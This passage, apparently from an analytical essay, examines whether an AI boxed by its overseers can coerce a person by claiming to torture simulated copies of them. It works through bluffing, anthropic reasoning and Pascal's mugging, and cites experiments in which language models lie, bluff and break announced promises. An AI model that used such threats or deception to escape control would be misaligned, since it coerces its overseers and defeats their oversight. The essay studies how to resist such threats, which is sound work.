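In the worked case, by contrast, three quarters of the simulation threats are bluffs, and the target gives in only once in 1,000 times. It gives in so rarely because the bluffer risks so little. A poker player who could bluff at a pot of 1,000 by betting a single chip should also expect a call almost every time. But the poker opponent risks only one chip by calling, while the target loses 400 if it refuses a real threat.

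When a poker player calls a bluff, the bluffer loses chips and reveals their cards, so the other players can revise their estimate of how often that person bluffs. Liar's Dice works the same way. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives rules in which each player secretly rolls a die, then players take turns making increasingly high claims about how many dice show a certain face. Anyone who doubts the last claim can challenge it. The players then reveal all the dice, and if the claim was false, the player who made it loses the game.

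Dave never sees anything comparable to the cards or the dice, so he has to estimate r by reasoning about p and b. Poker researchers can count bluffs, but only because they can see every hand. *Poker Arena* (2026), a benchmark for language models, counts a bet as a bluff if the hand's equity, roughly the share of the pot it can expect to win, is below 0.35. In its worked example, the model Grok made six bluffs, about 5.5% of its aggressive moves after the first shared cards were dealt, and four succeeded.

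In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten language models played 900,000 hands of poker in batches of 100. After each hand the organisers showed both players' cards, even if one had folded, so that the models could learn each other's habits faster. A target of simulation threats would need a similar reveal after each threat to learn from experience.

### Evidence that there is a threatener

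The message is important evidence because it shows that somebody is making threats. Suppose that before it arrived, the target saw only a 1 in 1,000 chance that any possible threatener was considering it as a target, and a 1 in 10 chance that such a party would be a runner. Its credence that there was a runner was then 1 in 10,000. Only a possible threatener would send the message, so the target now knows that there is one. If all non-runners bluff, its credence that there is a runner is now 1 in 10, a thousand times higher than before.

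The target's credence that there is a bluffer has also risen a thousandfold, from 0.0009 to 0.9. The entire change comes from learning that there is a threatener of one kind or the other, even though its size may make the claim seem very persuasive.

The figure p = 0.1 is already conditional on a threatener existing. A target that starts from 0.1 and raises its credence on receiving a threat counts the same evidence twice. The opposite mistake is to reason that cheap talk carries no information and so keep believing that the chance of a runner is 1 in 10,000. How surprising the message should be depends on the target. Dave already knew there was an AI in the box with a reason to threaten him, while Dr. Evil may not have expected to hear from the Philosophy Defense Force.

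### The objection that people usually tell the truth

The argument so far assumes that threateners will lie whenever it pays, but many people won't. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 experiments in which people could lie for money and no one could prove it. In a typical experiment, the subject rolls a die or tosses a coin in private, reports the result and is paid more for a higher report. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person has lied, but can compare a group's reports with what chance would produce.

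The data cover more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, they gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the highest possible payment was a dollar, they took home about 62 cents, compared with 50 cents if everyone had been honest. In a coin-tossing experiment, this average would mean that about one in four of those who tossed the losing side lied. Raising the stakes made little difference, even when people could gain 50 dollars by lying.

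If non-runners were equally reluctant to lie, the target would have a problem. Anything that keeps the share of bluffers below a third makes the claim credible enough to act on:

| Share of non-runners that bluff (b) | Share of claims that are true (r) | Average loss from refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 40 | refuse |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 44 | refuse |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 73 | refuse |
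| 1/3 | 0.25 | 100 | either |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 123 | yield |
| 0.02 | 0.85 | 339 | yield |

With b = 0.25, the target should give in, and the few unscrupulous non-runners would collect 1,000 from each person they threatened. So the objection is serious, but its success depends on whether threateners resemble the people in these experiments.

There are good reasons to think they don't. Abeler and colleagues left out any study in which people could choose whether to take part after hearing the rules. That was sensible for measuring how honest people are in general, but those who threaten others have chosen to do so. A party willing to threaten to torture a million people is probably also willing to lie about it. If nine out of ten non-runners of that sort would bluff, r is 0.11.

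Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why people were so honest. When the chance of a winning draw rose from 10% to 60%, so that a claim to have won looked less suspicious, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. People lied less when the experimenter could see the true result. The researchers concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. The desire to look honest probably restrains a blackmailer less, because it has already given up most of its chance of looking like a decent person.

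In most of these experiments, nobody had to decide whether to believe a report, because Abeler and colleagues deliberately left out games between a sender and a receiver. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) tested a simplified version of Crawford and Sobel's sender-receiver game, mostly on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the secret number. The sender earned most if the receiver's choice was higher than the secret number by a fixed amount that both players knew.

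With a gap of 4, the sender's and receiver's interests are so far apart that in equilibrium the messages mean nothing and the receiver always chooses 5. But over 580 rounds played by students, the correlation was 0.39 between the secret number and the message, and 0.54 between the message and the receiver's choice. Both should have been zero in theory. Senders were more truthful, and receivers more trusting, than the theory predicts.

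Receivers lost points by trusting the messages too much. They averaged 65.84 points a round, and would have averaged 71.59 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. But the messages contained information. When the sender said "5", the secret number averaged 3.25, and a receiver who responded by choosing 3 would have averaged about 80 points. The best strategy was to use the messages but allow for exaggeration. Receivers didn't get better at this over 31 rounds, although the computer showed both players the secret number after each one.

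It would be harder to allow for exaggeration in a simulation threat. A sender who reports a 3 as a 5 still reveals something, because the same sender might have reported a 7 as a 9. But "I am running copies of you" is the only claim that could serve a threatener's purpose, so there is no lesser claim to compare it with.

Crawford explains results like these by supposing that people start from the literal meaning of a message and reason only a step or two beyond it. Some senders expect receivers to believe them, so they exaggerate by the amount of the gap, and some receivers expect this and subtract that amount. He uses the same idea to explain why the Germans fell for inflatable tanks before D-Day, even though these were "nearly costless, easily faked, messages from enemies". Some targets will no doubt believe a simulation threat for similar reasons. That makes bluffing profitable, which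 gives the other targets more reason to refuse.

### Lying and bluffing by language models

The threatener in Armstrong's story is an AI, and several experiments have now tested how often language models lie or bluff. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game and collected 39,569 messages. The models mostly stated the true number plus their own bias, and rarely used the vague messages that the theory predicts. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

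A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. On a scale where 1 means the receiver learns everything, the messages scored 0.82 at the largest bias, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. (These figures leave out one model, which too often failed to answer in the required format.) Telling the models to maximise their own payoff hardly changed the results. The models trained to reason step by step could be strategically vague, but seldom were unless prompted. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, these models gave a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages.

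Models look much less reliable when they announce what they will do. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a public announcement of their next move in one of six games, then let them choose a different move in private. The models chose a different move in 56.6% of cases, and the written reasoning of most models usually showed no sign that they had noticed they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had written the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they hadn't chosen to make.

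Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that difficulty in *When Agents Lie*. In each of ten rounds per game, groups of five models planned in private, announced a move, and then made one. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anybody makes, but it broke its word 61.9% of the time in a game where one player has to bear a cost or all of them lose. The rates for Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. Where the rates were highest, the models had usually stated in their private plans that they would make a different move from the one they announced.

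Some of these lies helped the whole group. In a game where diners split a restaurant bill equally, Llama's agents kept announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones. Claude's agents all broke their word in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, after they had seen the results. A threatener whose claim nobody can check doesn't get that kind of feedback.

A player who ignores the possibility of bluffing is at a disadvantage in a poker-like game. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports tests on Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden numbers. The OpenAI models tested generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. Solly, an agent trained specifically for the game, won 55% of 1,000 hands against one of them, o3.

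The closest parallel to a threat comes from *Age of LLM* (2026), in which pairs of models fight a simulated war and can send each other free, non-binding messages. The rules didn't tell them to bluff, but MiMo 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro pretended to be stronger than they were in about half of the messages they sent near the end of games they were losing. Gemini Flash 3.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max almost never bluffed.

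If those rates held for simulation threats, the target's decision would depend heavily on which model was in the box. The target should refuse if b = 0.5, but if "almost never" means 2% of the time, r would be 0.85 and the target should yield. But the same model can be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every promise in another, so a rate from a war game is a poor guide to what a model would say to get out of a box. A model with a stronger reputation for honesty could also gain more from a single bluff.

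## How the number of copies changes the chance of being one

Suppose the target thinks a claim like the one it received is true with probability r. If the threatener is bluffing, only the original is reading the threat. If the threatener is running N = 1,000,000 copies, then 1,000,001 people are reading it, and all but one are copies.

The number of copies affects how likely the target is to be a copy if the claim is true. It may also affect how likely the claim is to be true, because a world with copies contains far more people in the target's position than a world without them. Philosophers disagree about this second effect. With r = 0.001, for example, one common rule gives a 0.001 chance of being a copy, and another gives 0.999.

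### Elga's argument for equal credence

Elga's indifference principle deals with the first effect. Elga starts with O'Leary, who is locked in the boot of his car overnight and unsure of the time. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but he would remember none at 2:00 either, so his memory gives him no reason to favour 1:00. Similarly, Dr. Evil can't use his memories of growing up to tell whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, since Dup has the same memories.

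This gives Dr. Evil reason to be unsure who he is, but not to think the two possibilities are equally likely. To argue that they are, Elga uses three cases about a man called Al, who knows the plan in advance each time.

In the first case, researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and he and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. In the second, the researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, but they duplicate Al whatever the result. The coin doesn't affect whether he is Al or the duplicate, so he should be as confident of being Al as in the first case. His credence in heads should be 0.1 when he wakes, and it should still be 0.1 if he then learns that he is Al.

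In the third case, a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads decides who wakes up. Al wakes if it lands heads and the duplicate wakes if it lands tails, while the other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. Elga argues that his credence in heads should remain 10%, because someone was going to wake up feeling exactly like this either way. If he trusted his memories instead, he would conclude that he was Al and that the coin had landed heads. But the duplicate would reason the same way after tails, so the researchers could be sure in advance that whoever woke would be confident the coin had landed heads, even though that had only a 10% chance of happening.

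Suppose that in the second case, where both men wake, Al learns what the person who wakes in the third case knows, namely that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. By Elga's argument, his credence in heads should then be 0.1, the same as if he had learned that he was Al. Both credences can be 0.1 only if he thinks "tails, and I am Al" and "tails, and I am the duplicate" are equally likely. Tails has a probability of 0.9, so each has a probability of 0.45. Since heads has a probability of 0.1 given that he is Al, "heads, and I am Al" has a probability of 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "heads, and I am the duplicate". His credence in being Al is therefore 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5.

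The same argument works for any two people in one world who can't tell their situations apart. If the claim is true and there are N copies, the target must assign the same credence, 1/(N + 1), to being the original and to being each copy. The target's chance of being a copy is then N/(N + 1), which is about 0.999999 for a million copies.

Elga illustrates the effect of large numbers with a story from Hartry Field. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that the program that supplies their experiences is labeled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If there are very many such brains, and he is confident that their experiences match his, he should be confident that he is one of them. But the maintenance man has seen the vats, and Al knows in all three cases that the duplicate exists. Dave has only read a message, and he can't use the principle to decide whether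 to believe it.

### Circularity and uncertainty

Azhar and colleagues accept what Elga says about the coin in the second case and reject what he says about the coma. In their view, the person who wakes there has both lost and gained information. He no longer knows who he is, and he knows that his identity depends on how the coin landed. Suppose that Al would have been 90% confident of being Al in the second case. Then on waking in the third, his credence in heads should be

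(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5,

not 0.1. It stays at 0.1 only if he was 50% confident of being Al to begin with, which is what Elga set out to prove. Elga replied to them by email that one could simply accept the step about the coma as a premise, provided that it was plausible in its own right. They agree that this would avoid the circle, but they don't find the premise plausible unless one already accepts the principle.

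Azhar and colleagues still accept equal credence as a default, so the objection gives the target only limited room to depart from it. The departure would also have to be large. To be even 50% confident of being the original among a million copies, the target would have to think itself a million times more likely to be the original than to be any particular copy.

Weatherson also objects, more generally, that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player can give good reasons for assigning a probability of 1/37 to each slot, but nobody can give good reasons for a precise probability that an American city will suffer a nuclear attack this century or, in Keynes's example, that copper will have a certain price in twenty years. Weatherson thinks Al's question about who he is resembles the question about copper. On this view, Al's ignorance doesn't justify a credence of 0.5, and he should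 have a range of credences instead. He can still treat the two possibilities alike by giving both the same range, such as 0.2 to 0.8.

To show how this could affect the coin in the coma case, Weatherson describes a gambler called Mack, who rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows how Mack chooses but knows nothing about the horses. She gives a probability of 1/6 to the die having landed on 2. Then she learns that Mack has won, which means the die landed on 2 only if horse 2 won the race. She has no idea how likely that was, so she no longer has a precise probability for the die either. In the same way, the person who wakes from the researchers' experiment learns that the coin's result depends on who he is. He is now as uncertain about the coin as he is about his identity, even though he knew the coin's chance before he slept.

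Weatherson's view can only make refusing look better to a target deciding whether to yield. H = 400, the loss the target expects from refusing if the claim is true, was based on the target then being almost certainly a copy. If that chance could instead be anything from 0 to 1, a target that cares only about itself could expect to lose anything from 0 to 400r by refusing. With r = 0.5, the expected loss is between 0 and 200, while yielding loses 100, so the range doesn't settle what to do. With r = 0.25 or less, refusing has an expected loss of at most 100, so it is at least as good as yielding. But this calculation treats r as fixed and doesn't address whether a larger N should raise it.

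Weatherson also argues that equal credence leads to paradox when the number of copies is infinite, which matters here because a threatener could claim infinitely many copies as easily as a million. In the example of Morgan and her duplicates, Dr. Evil makes them all immortal, wipes their memories every fifty years, and writes two numbers on each one in invisible ink. The number on the left leg identifies the duplicate, and the number on the right leg is how many times he has wiped her memory. Suppose Morgan learned that her left-leg number was 57. Only 58 of the infinitely many possible numbers for her right leg are 57 or lower, so she should be certain that the right-leg number is larger. But if she learned instead that her right-leg number was 68, the same reasoning should make her certain that the left-leg number was larger. Whichever number she learned, she would conclude that the other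 was larger.

Elga could reply that infinity causes problems for many principles of probability. Weatherson tries to block this reply with an example in which an infinite process is possible but has probability zero. Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him if it lands on 6. Otherwise he will release Odysseus, make two duplicates of him as he was when he came in, and roll again to decide whether to torture both duplicates or make two duplicates of each. He will continue until he tortures someone. Odysseus has a 1 in 6 chance of torture on the next roll. But however many rolls it takes, more than half of all the Odysseuses who ever exist will be tortured, so by counting them he seems to have a chance above 1/2. The two calculations can conflict because the process might never end. A threat with a definite, finite number of copies avoids this difficulty.

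### Two ways to compare a world with copies to a world without

Suppose you wake up alone in a white room and learn that a fair coin toss decided how many people are in rooms like yours, one for heads or a million for tails. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who exist, without favouring a world for having more of them. If the people in these rooms are the only observers, your credence in tails should stay at 1/2. According to the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis becomes more probable in proportion to the number of people it places in your exact situation, so you should think tails a million times more likely than heads.

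Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, set out a general framework for comparing such rules. They found that, in an idealised setting, the leading approaches agree that the existence of life in our universe, where the laws of physics seem finely tuned for it, is evidence that there are many universes. The approaches disagree in cases like the white room.

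In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues build on that framework and explain the self-indication assumption by adding to each world the possibility that you never exist in it. In the white-room example, you might occupy any of a million places in the tails world but only one in the heads world, so nearly all of the heads world's probability goes to your not existing. When you find that you do exist, you can rule that out, which leaves very little of the heads world's probability. The self-sampling assumption excludes that possibility by treating your existence as certain in any world that has observers.

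Both rules can be applied to the threat. For now, let the only observers be the target and any copies. There are three possibilities, and the rules weight them as follows:

| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false and I am the original | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| The claim is true and I am the original | r/(N + 1) | r |
| The claim is true and I am a copy | rN/(N + 1) | rN |

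The self-sampling weights add up to 1, so they are already probabilities. Under self-indication, each person gets the full weight of their world instead of a share of it, and the weights add up to rN + 1. Dividing by this total gives a chance of being a copy of

rN / (rN + 1).

With N = 1,000,000, the results are:

| Credence before counting copies (r) | Chance of being a copy, self-sampling | Chance of being a copy, self-indication |
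|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.999996 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.5 |

Under self-sampling, the chance of being a copy can never exceed r, the prior probability that the claim is true. Going from a thousand copies to a million hardly changes this chance, because with a thousand copies the target is already almost certain to be a copy if the claim is true. Under self-indication, the chance depends on the product of r and the number of copies N, so a threatener whose claim is a thousand times less credible can compensate by claiming a thousand times as many copies.

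### What a bluffer gains from a larger number

In the worked case, the target should yield when its credence in the claim is above Y/H = 0.25. Self-indication raises that credence from r to r(N + 1)/(rN + 1), which includes the small chance that the claim is true and the target is the original. With a million copies, it exceeds 0.25 whenever r is above 1 in 3,000,004. A target that reasons this way will therefore yield even if only about one in three million such claims is true.

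The limit on bluffing is much higher if targets follow the self-indication assumption. In the previous section, with 100 runners, there could be 300 bluffers before targets began to refuse every claim. Under this assumption, there could be about 300 million.

If that isn't enough, a bluffer can claim ten times as many copies. When r is 0.001, a claim of 333 copies is enough to make the target yield. When r is one in a billion, it takes a little over 333 million, but typing the larger number takes no more effort. A runner can't raise its number so easily, because running more than 5 million copies would cost it more than it stands to win. Very large claims should therefore come almost entirely from bluffers. This is one reason for r to fall as N rises, but r has to fall fast enough to offset the increase in N.

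A defender of the self-indication assumption can admit that it has a problem: anyone can invent hypotheses with more copies of you faster than you can find reasons to lower your credence in them. Someone could suggest that your closet contains Graham's number of people having exactly your experiences. Graham's number comes from a mathematical proof and is far too large to write out in digits. Unless your credence in this hypothesis is almost unimaginably small, the assumption implies that you are probably in the closet.

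A defender of the self-indication assumption replies that other respectable theories have the same problem. Expected utility theory, which ranks choices by adding up the value of each possible outcome times its probability, goes wrong in a similar way when someone promises to save an enormous number of lives. Few people conclude that saving lives is worthless, or that saving more lives is no better than saving fewer. They keep using the theory in ordinary cases and treat the enormous numbers as an unsolved problem. Perhaps we should do the same with the self-indication assumption.

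In the best-known objection to the self-indication assumption, a "presumptuous philosopher" hears of two cosmological theories that fit the evidence equally well, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells the physicists not to bother with the experiment that would decide between them, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly right. The philosopher may be wrong, but the physicists didn't choose the number of observers to exploit the assumption. A threatener chooses the number of copies for its effect on the target, so a rule that works well enough in cosmology could still be a bad one for answering threats.

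### Why some philosophers accept the rule anyway

The main rival to the self-indication assumption also has strange consequences. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* compares two futures, one in which 100 billion people ever live and one in which 100 quadrillion do. You are among the first 100 billion. If the larger future was no more likely to contain you, your early position is a million times more probable in the smaller one, so you should expect humanity to end soon. The self-indication assumption cancels this doomsday argument because, under it, your existence first makes the larger future a million times more probable.

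The paper argues that every alternative to the assumption requires accepting the doomsday argument and some even odder conclusions. Suppose the only serious danger to a long and populous future is a nuclear device that will destroy the world if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. Under the alternatives, people living before the draw should expect a 47, because otherwise they would be surprisingly early in history. The paper rejects this as absurd, since the chance is plainly 1 in 50.

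The self-indication assumption is attractive in the case of people who live early in history because two effects cancel. The assumption raises the probability of a larger future, and their early date lowers it again. The date can do this because they can tell that they are early, so the extra people in the larger future are not in their situation. With a simulation threat, the effects do not cancel. Every copy of Dave is in exactly Dave's situation, so he has no second piece of evidence to offset the increase.

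Armstrong defends the rule differently, arguing that it is mostly ordinary Bayesian updating. If your universe contains no exact duplicates of you, the rule gives you the same update as an outsider who learns that you exist. This defence does not extend to the threat, because there it is uncertain whether you have duplicates. An outsider who learns that somebody with Dave's experiences is reading the AI's message learns nothing about whether the message is true, since somebody would be reading it either way. An outsider who starts at r = 0.001 stays there, while Dave moves to 0.999 under the self-indication assumption. They would still disagree even if Dave told the outsider everything he knows about the AI.

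### When the two rules agree

The gap between the rules shrinks if simulation threats are common. Suppose 1,000 people in one world receive threats and exactly one of the threateners is a runner. The recipients then consist of 1,000 originals and a million copies, so the fraction who are copies is

1,000,000 / 1,001,000 = 0.999.

Suppose M people receive threats, a share r of the threats are true, and each true threat involves N copies. There are then M originals and rMN copies, so the fraction who are copies is rMN/(M + rMN) = rN/(rN + 1). This is the self-indication formula, but here it comes from counting people in one world. The self-sampling assumption gives the same answer because the number of recipients is the same whichever threats are true.

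Dave knows his own name, so he can't be a copy of any of the other 999 people, but his name doesn't tell him whether his threatener is the runner. If everyone who received a threat briefly forgot their name, each should be 99.9% confident of being a copy. Remembering that he is Dave gives him no reason to change this figure, provided that his threatener is as likely as any other to be the runner.

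This affects how to read the calculation in the previous section, which had 1,000 possible threateners, 100 runners and 400 claims. If all of those threateners existed and each runner made a million copies, 400 originals and 100 million copies would receive the threat, and any of them should yield. The result that a target is indifferent when r = 0.25 instead assumes that there is only one threatener, which could be any of the 1,000 possibilities, and that the number of copies doesn't change how likely the target thinks the claim is to be true.

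Even when threats are common, the two assumptions give different answers if a doubt applies to every threat at once. For example, if simulations can't be conscious, no threat has ever produced a copy. Suppose the target gives a probability of 0.01 to conscious simulations being possible, and thinks that one threat in ten would be true if they were. Overall, r is 0.001. On the self-indication assumption, the chance of being a copy is 0.999, as before. On the self-sampling assumption, applied to everyone who receives a threat, it is about 0.01. The target is almost certainly a copy if conscious simulations are possible, but on this second assumption the number of copies doesn't make that possibility any more likely.

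The target therefore has to separate its doubt about this threatener from its doubt about the world. In the first section, p = 0.1 came from multiplying a probability of 0.5 that the threatener could make copies, 0.5 that it was running them and 0.4 that they were conscious. Suppose that such threats are common, that the doubt about consciousness is about the world, and that the other two doubts vary between threateners. Then even on the self-sampling assumption, the target's chance of being a copy is almost 0.4. It would lose about 160 on average by refusing, compared with 40 if it considered only its own threatener, so it should yield.

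Dave has no record of simulation threats to count, so he may prefer to treat his as the only one. He would still have to choose a reference class, the group of existing observers from which he assumes he was randomly drawn. The formula rN/(N + 1) includes only Dave and his copies. If he also includes the rest of humanity, the self-sampling assumption gives a very different answer.

Dogramaci and colleagues show the effect with the Sleeping Beauty problem. A fair coin decides whether a woman wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), and on the second waking she has forgotten the first. Each time she wakes, she sees green. Self-sampling gives tails a probability of 1/2, and self-indication gives it 2/3. If she also wakes on an earlier day and sees red, however the coin lands, self-sampling gives each of the two heads days a probability of 1/4 and each of the three tails days 1/6. Seeing green rules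 out the red days, which leaves 1/4 for heads and 2/6 for tails, so the probability of tails becomes 4/7. Adding more red days to both outcomes brings it closer to 2/3.

In Dave's case, the other people on Earth correspond to the red days. Suppose there are 8 billion of them. About one person in 8,000 is in Dave's situation if the AI's claim is true, but only one in 8 billion if it is false. Dave is therefore about a million times more likely to find himself in that situation if the claim is true. With r = 0.001, his chance of being a copy is 0.999 under self-sampling as well.

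The two rules differ again for larger numbers of copies, because self-indication puts no limit on the likelihood ratio. Under the self-sampling assumption, the probability of Dave's situation can't exceed 1 however many copies the AI claims, so the ratio can't exceed about 8 billion, and no number of copies will persuade him to yield if r is below about 1 in 24 billion.

Dave could keep his answer at 0.001 by insisting that only people in exactly his situation count, but this rule gets a simple case wrong. Suppose there are ten people in ten rooms. If a fair coin landed heads, one of them has a red jacket and nine have blue ones. If it landed tails, all ten have red jackets. You see that yours is red, which should make you think tails ten times more likely than heads. But if your reference class includes only people who see a red jacket, everyone in it sees one whichever way the coin landed,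 so you learn nothing about the coin. A target that wants to resist large claims does better to ask whether r should fall as N rises than to adopt such a narrow reference class.

### A bias against being a copy

You could also resist by rejecting equal credence and considering yourself less likely to be a copy than an original. Dogramaci and colleagues explore this idea, mainly in relation to cosmology. Some theories imply that the universe contains vast numbers of "Boltzmann brains", which form by chance and exist only for a moment, having a random experience. If most observers with your evidence are Boltzmann brains, equal credence requires you either to doubt the theory or to doubt that you are seeing the world as it is.

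The usual answers to scepticism may not remove the problem. One answer is that we are entitled to trust our own senses, since otherwise we could never find anything out. This gives each person a reason to trust themselves, but no reason to think that other people aren't deceived. Under equal credence, though, a person can't trust their own senses without also believing that few people with similar experiences are deceived. Suppose someone began to develop the technology for putting people's brains in vats, and it looked very likely to succeed. A person who accepted equal credence and was determined to trust their senses would have to be confident that the technology would fail or that humanity would end first. Similarly, a target that insists it is at least 99% likely to be the original must be about 99% sure that the threatener is bluffing.

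Dogramaci and colleagues suggest a discount for deceived observers. With a discount factor of 0.1, for example, you would think yourself ten times less likely to be any given deceived observer than to be any given undeceived one in the same world. If δ is the discount factor and all the copies count as deceived, the chance of being a copy becomes

rδN / (δN + 1)

under self-sampling, again with only the target and its copies in the reference class, and

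rδN / (rδN + 1)

under self-indication. In both cases the discount has the same effect as multiplying the number of copies by δ. A million discounted copies count for as much as 100,000 ordinary ones. With r = 0.001, the self-sampling answer is still 0.001 to three decimal places. The self-indication answer falls only from 0.999 to 0.990, and the threatener can restore it by claiming ten million copies.

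A threatener can overcome any fixed discount by claiming more copies. To bring the self-indication answer below 1/2 when r = 0.001 and N is a million, the factor would have to be less than 0.001. If the threatener then claimed a billion copies, it would have to be less than 0.000001. A factor that kept shrinking in this way would be a prejudice against large numbers of copies in particular, rather than a general distrust of the idea that one is deceived, and would need a separate justification.

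Even a modest discount has awkward results. Suppose one undeceived person exists on Monday, and a fair coin tossed that evening determines whether the one person who exists on Tuesday is deceived (heads) or undeceived (tails). With a factor of 0.1, under the self-sampling version, the person on Monday should give heads a probability of 20/31, about 0.65, even though the coin has not yet been tossed. Under the self-indication version, the probability remains 1/2.

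Both versions have trouble with a simpler case. You are about to open your eyes and see a red wall, and there is a tiny chance that the colour is only a trick of the lighting. If the discount applies only to people who are currently deceived, then if there is a trick, it applies to you once your eyes are open, but not before. You can therefore predict that opening your eyes will make you more confident that there is no trick, whether or not there is one.

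It is also hard to say who counts as deceived. Someone who presses a button marked "red light" and then sees a white wall look red is not fooled, so a mismatch between experience and reality isn't enough. Dogramaci and colleagues point out that a natural definition, on which people are deceived if their evidence supports badly wrong beliefs, is circular, because the discount is supposed to help determine which beliefs the evidence supports.

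The discount is especially circular for the copies in a simulation threat, because whether they qualify for it depends on what it leads them to believe. If the discount is strong enough that everyone who reads the threat should be confident of being the original, the copies are badly wrong and qualify for it. With a factor of 0.1 under self-indication, everyone should instead be 99% confident of being a copy. The copies are then right, and it is no longer clear why the discount should apply to them.

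## Claims of enormous numbers and very small probabilities

A target can resist ever larger claims only if its credence in them falls fast enough as the number of copies rises. A common rule for setting credences, which favours simple hypotheses, makes it fall far too slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed this out in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), using a threat against simulated strangers instead of copies of the target.

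### The mugger and the simplicity prior

In Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century argument for believing in God, even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. In Yudkowsky's version, which avoids infinities, a stranger asks you for five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if you refuse.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3 to the power of 3, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger.

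A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis more initial probability the less information it takes to state. In the best-known version, Solomonoff induction, each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. The stranger's story requires a wizard and an outer universe with its own laws of physics. Suppose describing them takes 1,000 bits. The story's probability is then about 1 in 10^301. If he threatened a googol people (10^100), the expected number of deaths would be about 10^−201, which you could ignore.

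He could instead threaten a googolplex people, which is 1 followed by a googol zeros. Defining that number might take ten more bits, which would make the story about a thousand times less likely, but the number of victims gains almost a googol zeros. The expected number of deaths is then enormous, so paying the five dollars seems worthwhile. Yudkowsky considered penalizing hypotheses that need a lot of computing, which would solve the problem. But the penalty would also give us a reason to think the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop would take less computing.

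In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal how likely it is that the mugger has magical powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 days minus one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

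Bostrom's mugger hears Pascal's probability before he names the reward. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) imagines a warier Pascal who refuses to answer first. He compares the trick to a game of naming the higher number, which the second player always wins. Yudkowsky's threat doesn't depend on the order, because the simplicity prior already fixes a probability for every number the stranger could name. Yudkowsky later complained that Bostrom's number was too small to show the problem, since he would put the chance that a random person has such powers below one in 1,000 quadrillion.

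### How fast the target's credence must fall

The number of copies in a simulation threat can affect the target in two ways. If the target follows the self-indication assumption, a larger N makes it more likely to be a copy, and it should yield when rN is above about 1/3. If it cares about the copies as much as itself and thinks that refusing would condemn them all, it expects to lose 400rN by refusing, and should yield when rN is above 1/4. (A target that cares only about itself and follows the self-sampling assumption, with only itself and its copies in the reference class, has neither problem.)

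In both cases what matters is the product rN, so a threatener gains nothing from a bigger number if r falls at least as fast as 1/N. Suppose r is 0.0001 for a claim of 1,000 copies. Then rN is 0.1 and the target refuses. If the threatener raises its claim to a million copies, the result depends on how r changes:

| How r falls as N rises | r for a million copies | rN | Target's response |
|---|---|---|---|
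| It doesn't | 0.0001 | 100 | yield |
| As 1/√N | 0.0000032 | 3.2 | yield |
| As 1/N | 0.0000001 | 0.1 | refuse |
| As 1/N² | 0.0000000001 | 0.0001 | refuse |

A target that both follows the self-indication assumption and cares about every copy uses N twice, once to raise its credence and once to raise the stakes, so r has to fall as fast as 1/N². In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai warned that it is easy to double-count in this way by accident.

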